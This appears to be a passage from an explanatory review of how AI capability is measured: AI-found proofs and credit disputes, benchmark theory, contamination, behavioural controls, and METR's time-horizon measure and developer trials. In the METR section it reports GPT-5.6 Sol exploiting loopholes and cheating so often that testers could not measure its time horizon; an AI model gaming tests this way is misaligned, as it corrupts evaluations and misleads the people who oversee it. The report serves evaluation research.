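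Clever methods can avoid trying every combination of values. But according to the ETH, the number of steps in the worst case must grow at least as fast as cⁿ for some fixed c greater than 1. An algorithm refutes the hypothesis if its worst-case running time grows more slowly than cⁿ for every c greater than 1. For example, 2^√n grows slowly enough, and is only 1,024 for 100 variables.

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced such an algorithm. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI's model found its proof on 16 October and that the company checked it in Lean the next day. The algorithm also counts how many solutions a puzzle has. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the Lean version establishes a slightly weaker time limit than the paper does, but it still refutes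 the ETH. Anyone relying on the paper's exact limit therefore has to read the paper's own argument.

Anthropic published its refutation in prose and in Lean. It said in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input, also on 16 October.

The ETH is a useful case for judging capability because most experts believed it, so a model that only repeated the prevailing view would have got it wrong. Hundreds of papers had assumed the ETH, according to The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics*.

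Russell Impagliazzo, who helped propose the hypothesis, said he would have preferred a human to refute it. He explained in an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* that people who solve a problem also share the thinking that led them there, which is often more valuable than the solution. He and two colleagues are helping to organise a review of the proofs, and they have asked people not to treat their involvement as certification, according to Enter.co. Because a Lean proof is available, much of their work will be explaining why the algorithm works.

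### How much people contributed

A proof checker can't tell anyone how a proof came about. For that, outsiders depend mostly on what the companies say.

| Result in 2026 | What people did, by the company's account |
|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean (Anthropic, August) | Wrote the one-line statement of the goal, and occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement |
| Navier–Stokes problem (OpenAI, September) | Directed about 10,000 AI agents |
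| Refutation of the ETH (Anthropic, October) | Nothing towards the core algorithm |
| Refutation of the ETH (OpenAI, October) | OpenAI says "our system" proved it |
| Invariant subspace counterexample (Anthropic, December) | Read and confirmed the argument, and improved the presentation |

The first row comes from Anthropic's paper on the project. Claude worked largely on its own for eleven days, but it had a proof by the mathematician Andrew Wiles to follow, so the result was more a huge feat of translation than a discovery.

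The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof, with a Lean version, that smooth flow can break down in finite time. According to Quanta Magazine, the agents worked under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. Hours before the announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster posted results on related problems, which he and Alpöge had obtained by following a programme that two other mathematicians began. OpenAI denies Buckmaster's account of how its work started, according to The Next Web. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) says the dispute raises the question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished work.

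None of this affects whether the theorem is true, but it does affect what we can conclude about the AI from the proof. If people had already found a promising approach, the proof is strong evidence that the system can carry out a difficult approach, but weaker evidence that it could have found the approach itself.

A discovery in biology led to a similar argument, but there was no Lean proof to settle even part of it. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, a bacterial defence that biologists have adapted for editing genes. CNN's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the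 Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

In *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, 2026), Anthropic answered that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't see them. That would rule out the most obvious ways for the Copenhagen work to have reached the agents. But it doesn't show how far Anthropic's staff steered the search, as Rodríguez Mestre suspected they had. A full record of their instructions would be much better evidence. As of early October, nobody knew what the enzymes do, and biologists will need laboratory experiments to find out.

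### How many attempts failed

A proof shows that a system succeeded once, and establishing a capability takes more than one success, even though nobody finds a valid proof of a hard theorem by guessing. A system that solves ten problems out of twelve is much more reliable than one that solves ten out of a thousand, but a company could publish the same ten proofs in either case.

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results" in the summer of 2026. Willison (2026), in a blog post of the same title, put the cost at under $2,000 per problem and noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. The cost is also uncertain, because the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes a sentence from OpenAI that could also mean $2,000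 for all ten.

Anthropic disclosed more about an attempt in August on the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that was then still open. An employee who isn't a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at it. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. He told it to try again, and after a day and a half with about 60 subagents it had a partial result. Someone who stopped after the first session would have concluded that the model couldn't make progress on the problem.

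Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that experts may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard, so some famous problems may have fairly easy solutions that nobody has looked for. If AI companies search the literature for such problems, their successes will overstate how well their models do on a typical open problem. The models still found solutions that people had missed, which is useful.

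A proof can be correct without being new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found existing solutions that the list's owner had missed. Experts had a milder complaint about OpenAI's ten results of 2026, telling Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly.

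A panel that advises OpenAI on mathematics has recommended that AI companies publish Lean proofs and explain how they chose the problems, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*. They should also publish the number of failures and the computing budget. Researchers could then compare two models on the same list of problems, as long as the newer one hadn't read the older one's solutions.

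### Tasks without a checker

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability.

A checker would create some of this gap even if a model were equally good at both kinds of task. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of finding a valid proof each time it tries, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

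1 − 0.99ᴺ

If a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt, its chance of finding at least one proof is 63% in 100 attempts and over 99% in 500, and Lean will identify the proof that works. If the same model writes 500 business plans and five are good, somebody has to find those five. Developers can also use a checker in training, by rewarding the model each time its answer passes. They have no equally reliable signal for a business plan.

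A sudden rise in the number of theorems a model can prove is weak evidence that it has become better at business plans. It is still stronger evidence than Deep Blue's victory was, because Anthropic describes the model that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem as general-purpose, and people can test such a model on other work.

Part of the gap may also come from how performance is measured. Two experts can give the same business plan very different marks, and a real improvement is easy to miss when it is smaller than the disagreement between graders.

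In much practical work, a rule can settle only part of what counts as success. Engineers can test whether an operating system starts up and runs a particular program, but no rule settles whether it is good enough for people to use. *Did Google’s AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) responds to that claim by stressing the importance of outside evaluation.

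## AI benchmarks: what a score assumes

Most benchmarks have an answer key, so people usually argue about what a score shows about a model's ability, and rarely about how many questions the model got right. Jo and Wilson, two researchers at MIT, hold that inferring ability from a score always depends on a theory of capability, even if the tester never states one.

### The theory behind an average

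The most common theory is so simple that few testers notice they are using it. It dates from the early twentieth century, when psychologists were working out how to interpret exam results:

observed score = true score + random error

The theory assumes that the error averages zero and is unrelated to ability. If a student took many equivalent versions of an exam, lucky guesses and careless slips would then cancel out, and the average would approach the true score. Anyone who reports a model's percentage of correct answers as its ability in mathematics relies on this theory, and also assumes that every question is equally informative, since each one counts the same.

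Jo and Wilson think the assumption about error is fairly reasonable for people but wrong for AI models. For a model, they would rewrite the formula like this:

observed score = true score + effect of wording + effect of settings + effect of context + … + random error

Asking more questions shrinks only the last term. If one team writes all the questions in a style that happens to suit a particular model, that model will keep its advantage however long the test is. Testers can reduce the problem by wording each question in many ways, but they still have to assume that their versions are typical of how people would ask it.

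### When some questions count for more

Item response theory drops the assumption that every question is equally informative. In its usual form, it says that

chance of a correct answer = σ(aθ − b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how strongly the chance of success depends on ability. If a is 1 for every question, the formula is the one used for chess ratings, in different units and with the question as the opponent.

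Suppose a test has ten questions, all with b = 0. Five have a = 2 and five have a = 0.5. A system with an ability of 0 has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly. A system with an ability of 1 has an 88% chance on each of the first five but only a 62% chance on each of the others, which may be badly worded. The first five therefore separate strong systems from weak ones much better.

| | Right answers, a = 2 | Right answers, a = 0.5 | Accuracy | Estimated ability |
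|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 60% | 0.57 |
| System B | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 60% | −0.05 |

The two systems have the same accuracy, but A gets a higher estimate because its errors fall mostly on the less informative questions. The tester adds up the a values of the questions each system got right, which gives 9 for A and 6 for B. The estimated ability is the value of θ at which the formula predicts that total.

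If all ten questions had a = 1, both systems would have a total of 6 and an estimated ability of 0.41. If the questions varied in difficulty, the estimates would usually change but would still be equal, even if A had solved the hard questions and B the easy ones. When a is the same for every question and both systems answer the same questions, the comparison depends only on how many each gets right. Difficulty affects the comparison when systems answer different questions, as in an adaptive exam, which chooses each question based on the previous answers.

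### Seven models and four theories

Jo and Wilson compared these two theories with two others that break ability down into skills. In one, each question requires certain skills. For example, 3 + 4 − 1 requires addition and subtraction. A system that lacks either skill will probably fail, though it might guess correctly, and a system with both might still make a mistake. The other theory also links the skills to each other, so that a weakness in one can help explain a weakness in another.

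Researchers tested seven small open models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, on eight tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard and LMentry benchmarks. The tasks included finding a rhyme, spotting the sarcastic sentence in a pair and choosing a film similar to four others. They asked each question in 20 versions, with different instructions and sometimes a different order of answer options.

Rewording the questions alone changed some models' accuracy on a task by as much as 15 percentage points, up for some models and down for others. With the original wording of a task about judging causes, a smaller Qwen model scored higher than the largest one, and a smaller Gemma model scored higher than a larger one. Averaging over the reworded questions reversed both rankings. Jo and Wilson also ran a quick check on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini and found the two models less sensitive to rewording. Their accuracy changed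 by at most 8 points on the film task and somewhat more on graduate-level science questions.

The average-score theory and item response theory generally ranked the models in the same order. Item response theory needed fewer questions and separated some models that had nearly the same average. One Qwen model was equally accurate at spotting sarcasm and at sorting words into categories, but item response theory rated its ability at spotting sarcasm lower because the sarcasm questions were easier.

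The two skill theories produced the most different scores for social reasoning. Several models did badly at choosing films, and in the simpler theory the only way to explain this was to lower their social reasoning scores. The other theory included a separate skill, world knowledge, which could account for much of the poor performance, so the models' social reasoning scores came out markedly higher. The models' answers were the same in both cases, and the difference came from the diagram of skills that Jo and Wilson had drawn beforehand.

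In this experiment, the choice of theory had little effect on which model did better at a task, but a large effect on which ability was judged weaker when a model did poorly.

### Two objections

Some AI researchers see benchmarks as engineering aids. A developer who makes dozens of small changes to a model needs a quick, standard number that shows whether each one helped. An average is easy to compute and explain, and on this view it doesn't matter much what it measures as long as it tracks the developer's intuition or the model's later performance. Jo and Wilson accept this use of benchmarks, but reply that developers still decide which differences in scores matter and which are noise, and that stating those assumptions needn't slow anyone down. Stating them would also help when someone later cites the same number as evidence of scientific progress, as often happens.

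Other researchers mainly want a benchmark to predict failures, safety incidents or user satisfaction, and don't mind whether its score corresponds to a named skill. Jo and Wilson largely agree, and accept that performance in real use may be the final test. But they think an explicit model of capability helps people understand what a score does and doesn't predict.

Both replies are reasonable, partly because Jo and Wilson require so little of a theory of capability. They count a plain average as one, so it is hard to deny that every capability claim assumes such a theory. A developer comparing two versions of a model on the same questions could state the theory in a sentence.

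They also propose an "Evaluation Card" on which testers would report what a higher score means, how the tasks are related, which sources of variation they averaged over or held fixed, and whether the conclusion holds under a different theory. The last item is probably the most useful, because if a model does better under every plausible theory, nobody has to decide which theory is right.

### What 445 benchmark papers reported

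Few benchmark developers now supply all this information. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, all from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 papers to 2,189, and an AI model removed the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 522. Then 29 experts chose the final 445 and answered 21 questions about each.

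| What the benchmark's developers did | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Offered evidence that it measures that | 53.4% |
| Reported uncertainty or used a statistical test to compare results | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions were contested, so only about 41% of the papers had a definition that most researchers would accept. In over a quarter of the benchmarks, developers chose some questions at least partly because they were easy to obtain. This can distort results in ways that are easy to miss. For example, some exams ban calculators, so exam writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's score on such an exam doesn't predict how well it will handle larger numbers.

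These figures describe what developers wrote, and a benchmark can be good even if its paper doesn't defend it. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without submitting them to a conference. When two experts assessed the same paper, they agreed only moderately. But the 16% is hard to excuse, because checking whether chance could explain a gap between two models requires very little work and no theory of intelligence.

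Bean and colleagues also examined in detail GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school mathematics word problems. They judged it a generally valid measure of performance on school mathematics, but wanted a clearer argument from anyone who uses it to measure logical reasoning. A model can fail a problem because it misreads the text, reasons badly or gets the arithmetic wrong, and a single score doesn't distinguish between these.

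### Do tests with the same name agree?

If several benchmarks measure reasoning, they should rank models in much the same order, and that order should differ from the order given by tests of something else. Psychologists have long checked their tests this way. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied the idea to 56 AI benchmarks, 17 of capabilities and 39 of safety, using 53 models from 31 families. They grouped the benchmarks by what their developers said they measured, dropped eight that couldn't rank models reliably, and calculated how similarly each pair of the remaining 48 ranked the models.

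The capability benchmarks agreed with each other fairly well, but sharing a capability label made little difference to how closely they agreed. Reasoning benchmarks often agreed with knowledge benchmarks as closely as with one another. Only summarisation was distinct from the other capabilities.

Safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed weakly or not at all. "Bias", for example, may cover several things that needn't go together, so Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the tests are badly made. As intended, benchmarks that test whether a model refuses harmful requests did measure something different from those that test whether it wrongly refuses harmless ones. Models that did well on the first kind tended to do badly on the second.

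Benchmarks that used another AI model to mark free-text answers tended to agree with each other, whatever they were supposed to measure. When Desai and colleagues separated these benchmarks from all the others, a shared format strongly predicted agreement between two benchmarks, but a shared subject no longer did.

They also found that BBQ, a test of social bias, may be mislabeled. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons poorly. BBQ's accuracy score agreed more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A company could therefore report less bias when its model has mainly become better at reading the question. Recent commercial releases often include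 this score and no other measure of bias.

Reasoning and knowledge may still be different abilities in AI models. Sühr and colleagues point out that benchmarks may agree mainly because of how much computing power went into training each model. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of general ability.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that ignoring model size causes this confusion. Psychologists have standard statistical methods for inferring hidden abilities from a set of scores. When researchers apply them to AI benchmarks, the main "ability" they find is often little more than the number of parameters. Kearns, who also worked on the review of 445 papers, built a statistical model in which size affects capabilities and capabilities affect scores, with some measurement error. It removed the dominant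 factor, and for benchmarks it hadn't used, it predicted results better than an alternative based on size-related trends. The improvement came from accounting for how developers build AI models, which testers of human intelligence had no reason to consider.

### Contamination

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes questions from the test. The model may then remember answers that it couldn't have worked out.

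A fairly small leak of benchmark answers can look like progress. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a benchmark's questions without having seen them, but has memorised the answers to a randomly chosen fifth. It will get all of that fifth right and 60% of the rest, for a score of 68%. An equally able model that has never seen the questions will score 60%.

One way to detect contamination is to compare a model's scores on questions published before and after its training cutoff. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, Melanie Mitchell gives the example of GPT-4, which did extremely well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. The sharp drop at that date is strong evidence that the model had seen the earlier problems, though the later ones might have been harder. Researchers have also written new problems in the style of GSM8K,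 and Bean and colleagues report that models did significantly worse on these than on the originals.

Contamination can happen without cheating, because people copy benchmark questions onto websites and developers collect text from the web. Even a developer who removes every copy may try many training methods and keep those that raise the score. After a few years of this, the field's methods may suit that benchmark particularly well. Secret questions protect against memorised answers, but they are less useful against this selection of methods, because methods that suit the public questions will probably suit secret ones of the same type.

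Developers also have commercial reasons to be careless. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes how OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and then used it to advertise its model o3. OpenAI and the benchmark's maker, Epoch AI, kept their partnership quiet until then, and had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on the problems. Branford and Kraft don't show that OpenAI broke this agreement, but an unwritten promise is weak protection for a test that so many people rely on. They also quote Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who said the company's Llama 4 "results were fudged a little bit" because the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

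Testers who check for contamination rely on a theory of the test. They assume that a right answer is evidence of ability only if the model had to work it out. This assumption is enough to justify writing new questions, regardless of what working something out involves inside the model.

### Measuring a curve instead of an average

Voudouris and colleagues have a more basic objection to benchmarks, which would hold even if no question ever leaked. They compare scoring a benchmark to measuring the temperature of a cup of tea without any theory of heat. An experimenter dips eight things into the tea: several glass tubes of unknown liquids, each with a single mark, a piece of chocolate and two people's hands. An item counts as responding if the liquid passes the mark, the chocolate melts or the person flinches. Five of the eight respond, so the experimenter reports the tea's temperature as 62.5%.

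That number makes no sense as a temperature, and it would change with different objects. But if a second cup scored 87.5% with the same eight objects, it would very probably be hotter. The comparison therefore casts more doubt on claims about how much better a new model is than on the claim that it is better at all.

Voudouris and colleagues instead propose varying the features that make a task hard and recording how often the model succeeds. In arithmetic, these features might be the number of steps, digits and carries. The invented figures below illustrate what this adds to an average score.

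| Digits in each number | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 100% | 100% | 60% | 20% | 0% | 56% |
| Model Q | 76% | 66% | 56% | 46% | 36% | 56% |

The models have equal averages, but they aren't interchangeable. A shop that adds up four-digit prices could rely on P but not on Q. Neither is reliable for ten-digit sums, though Q will at least sometimes be right.

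Voudouris and colleagues don't think item response theory solves this problem, at least as AI researchers normally use it. Researchers estimate a question's difficulty from the systems' answers, so a question counts as hard because many systems got it wrong. Two questions with the same estimated difficulty may need quite different skills, and researchers can't tell from the estimates how to write another question that is equally hard. The estimates also depend on which systems took the test, so adding a stronger model can change them even though the other systems' abilities stay the same.

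Testers can deal with part of this by fixing each question's values and keeping them when new models arrive. A more thorough solution is to rate each task in advance for what it demands. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* describes newer methods that do this with a written scoring guide, so that a model's estimated capabilities don't depend on the other models in the sample. Psychologists also sometimes combine item response theory with a theory of the task. In working memory research, for example, they can predict which lists will be harder to recall before anyone tries them.

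The approach works well for arithmetic because anyone can count digits. It is much less clear what makes one contract law question or research problem harder than another, and Voudouris and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows which features matter for most tasks people care about.

They also hope that such curves will let testers extrapolate to tasks that are too dangerous to try, as engineers estimate the strength of a material without breaking it. That works only if the same features still determine difficulty beyond the tested range. Wedgwood made a similar assumption about his shrinking clay and calculated that a furnace was hotter than the Sun's surface. A tester who extrapolates from harmless chemistry to a chemical weapon would need independent evidence that the dangerous task isn't difficult in some new way.

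### Controls from research on animals and infants

Mitchell thinks AI researchers should learn from scientists who study animals and babies, who also have to work out the abilities of subjects that can't reliably explain themselves. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a 2025 talk at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, uses the story of a horse to show why controls are needed.

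Clever Hans was a horse in Germany in the early 1900s who answered questions by tapping a hoof. He could apparently do arithmetic, read a clock and name the composer of a piece of music. People suspected his trainer of signalling to him, but he could answer when the trainer was away, and official investigators decided in 1904 that his abilities were real. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then had people ask Hans questions they couldn't answer themselves, and also stopped Hans from seeing the questioner's face. Hans failed in both cases. He had been stopping when he saw small changes in people's expressions.

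Asking Hans more arithmetic questions would not have revealed this, because he would have kept answering correctly. Pfungst had to think of another way Hans could be producing the same answers, then find a situation in which that method would fail.

Research on infants shows how long this can take. In 2007 psychologists showed babies one puppet struggling up a hill, a second helping it and a third pushing it down. Most babies reached for the helper, which suggested that they preferred kind behaviour. Five years later another team noticed that the climber bounced when it reached the top. When they made it bounce at the bottom, the babies' preference changed. The original team's first author replied with new experiments. In 2024 a much larger study in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell argues that such exchanges are normal in psychology but rare in AI,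 where reviewers often dismiss replications as lacking novelty.

Mitchell has used the same approach on AI models. In 2023 other researchers reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on several tests of analogy. In one kind of question, abc changes to abd, and the test-taker has to say what pqrs should change to. Mitchell and a colleague, Martha Lewis, rewrote such questions with the alphabet in a different order or with symbols in place of letters. People did about as well as before, but the GPT models did substantially worse.

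Mitchell's group also studied puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. They asked three reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, to state the rule as well as give the answer. When the models answered correctly, they stated the intended rule only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Some of the unintended rules they gave concerned the numbers that stood for colours in the text version of the puzzle, which people never saw.

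Controls can also reveal an ability that a score misses. When the same models had to work from pictures, they mostly failed, partly because of poor vision. They sometimes stated the right rule but then got the grid's size wrong.

These models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about what current ones can do. The controls are still useful because testers can rerun them on each new model. If a new model handles the altered alphabets as well as the ordinary one, familiarity with the ordinary alphabet can't explain its success.

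### How much theory the critics require

These critics ask for theories of the task and the test, not of what minds are. To show that Hans wasn't doing sums, Pfungst needed to know only that someone doing sums doesn't have to see the questioner's face, not what thinking is. Voudouris and colleagues require a theory of what makes a task hard, and Jo and Wilson require a statement of how ability is supposed to produce a score.

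Testers who use a broad word such as "reasoning" have to define the ability they mean, and the definition will be at least a small theory of one part of intelligence. Suppose a model fails analogy problems that use the reordered alphabet. One person may say that it can't really reason by analogy, and another may say that it can but has trouble with unfamiliar alphabets. They agree about the results but disagree about what analogical reasoning includes. Jo and Wilson faced a similar choice when they decided whether to treat world knowledge as a separate skill.

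Testers can often measure a gain without defining reasoning. The rules about colour codes seem like worse reasoning to Mitchell partly because they are unlikely to work on other puzzles. Testers can check this by writing new puzzles on which the intended rule and the colour-code rule give different answers. If a new model gets those puzzles right and the old one doesn't, testers have found a gain that matters to anyone who wants puzzles solved, whether or not they call it reasoning.

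## Task length and real work: from test results to practical effect

It is hard to tell from a benchmark score how much of a person's work a model could do. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, therefore reports the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR has also run trials with working programmers and examined research inside Anthropic, so people can compare its test results with effects on real work.

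### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR introduced the measure, the 50% time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure:

1. METR collects over a hundred self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, all of which a computer can mark.
2. It pays skilled people to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. For the rest it relies mainly on experts' estimates.
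3. It runs the AI model six times on each task, and people check suspicious runs for cheating.
4. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%.

The curve has the form

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon and k measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The invented figures below fit a curve with h = 4 hours and k = 1.

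| Time the task takes a person | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's success rate | 94% | 80% | 50% | 20% |

This model has a 50% time horizon of 4 hours and an 80% time horizon of 1 hour. These hours measure how long the tasks take people, not how long the model can work alone. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

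METR's method uses item response theory, with the time humans take as the measure of a task's difficulty. It avoids one of Voudouris and colleagues' complaints, since a task doesn't count as hard just because AI systems fail at it.

### What human time leaves out

The time a task takes people only partly predicts how hard it is for a machine, although the method assumes that longer tasks are harder. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If human time were all that mattered, it would have succeeded about half the time on each task.

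METR also has to exclude some long jobs. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems would take a person a thousand hours, but METR would call that a one-hour task done a thousand times.

How long a task takes also depends on who does it. METR's contractors are new to each project, so a "two-hour task" is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam cites an estimate that someone who knows the project might be up to ten times faster.

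Critics object more to the tasks than to the timing. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* calls many of them contrived and quotes METR's own list of how they differ from real work. A computer scores every task, none involves dealing with other agents, and very few penalize a single mistake.

METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged the whole result rather than only whether it passed automatic tests. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that software project maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed such tests, because the code was poor or broke project conventions.

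These problems make the number of hours a poor guide to what a model can do at work. They matter less for comparisons between models if they affect each model about equally, as with the *Engine Reporter*'s overestimates of water.

### The trend and its ceiling

METR originally found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts growth since 2024 at about tenfold a year, or a doubling in under four months. The table combines METR's own figures with those that Metavert and other writers took from METR.

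| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2 seconds |
| o3 | About 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About 4.9 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | About 5.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 hours |

Lee (2026) reports in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Most of the original tasks had taken people 8 hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

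The formula shows why the estimates become so uncertain. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of eight-hour tasks, the longest in the test. Its time horizon is 16 hours if k is 2, 32 hours if k is 1, and 128 hours if k is 0.5. A few failures on the longest tasks can change k enough to move the estimate by days.

Cheating makes time horizons even harder to measure. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited loopholes more often than any public model METR had evaluated. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if runs with cheating counted as failures and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR said neither figure was a robust measurement. Excluding those runs didn't help, because that removed data from some of METR's most informative tasks.

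A measure can still be useful at its ceiling. Mythos Preview's result of "at least 16 hours" puts it well ahead of GPT-5, though not clearly ahead of Opus 4.6, whose interval includes 16 hours. But Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 attempted the same kind of tasks, so a tester could compare them task by task.

Testers can also demand a higher success rate. Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the tasks still leave plenty of room to measure improvement at an 80% success rate, and more at 95%. Naam puts Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon at 4 hours, well within the range of task lengths. METR doesn't report a 99% time horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

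Longer tasks would extend the range the tests can measure, but they would be expensive. Timing three people on each of 50 forty-hour tasks would take 6,000 hours of skilled work. In July 2026 METR proposed an alternative, the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which an AI agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper only below that budget.

METR tried this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had spent roughly $2,500 per 1% increase in speed, a figure METR calls very uncertain. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, six AI models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. GPT-5's apparent gains were noise, while Opus 4.8 produced a real improvement of about 1.5%. The contest has no list of tasks for a model to finish, though it can run out of possible improvements.

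### Two trials with software developers

In early 2025, METR tested whether AI saved experienced programmers time. It recruited 16 developers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. They listed real tasks they needed to do, such as fixing bugs, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

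The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster. They took 19% longer when they were allowed to use it (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. Nate Rush, who worked on the study, said in IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* that the study couldn't properly explain why the developers were so wrong.

The slowdown doesn't contradict the rising test scores. METR's tests measure whether a model can finish an unfamiliar, self-contained job alone, while the trial measured whether using a model saved time for developers who already knew their projects extremely well. That difference may explain the slowdown, but the trial can't confirm it because METR didn't vary how well the developers knew their projects.

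METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reported data on 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the same developers, later trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new intervals include zero, so the second trial on its own doesn't show that AI saved time. METR thinks AI probably saved more time than these figures suggest, because many developers no longer wanted to work without it. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

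Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. On five of them AI saves 1 hour, and on the other five it saves 8. Using AI on all ten would save 45 of the 100 hours. If the developer submits only the first five tasks to the trial, METR will measure a saving of 10%, however carefully it randomises them.

Drug trials have a similar problem when patients won't enroll because they might get the placebo. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, or setting the tasks itself. It could also assign AI to some developers and not others, but then the developers keenest on AI would be even less likely to sign up.

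### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI's November 2026 report, *Research acceleration*, includes figures on work that the company's researchers hand to AI agents. The table shows the report's figures for the share of that work the agents completed without help.

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

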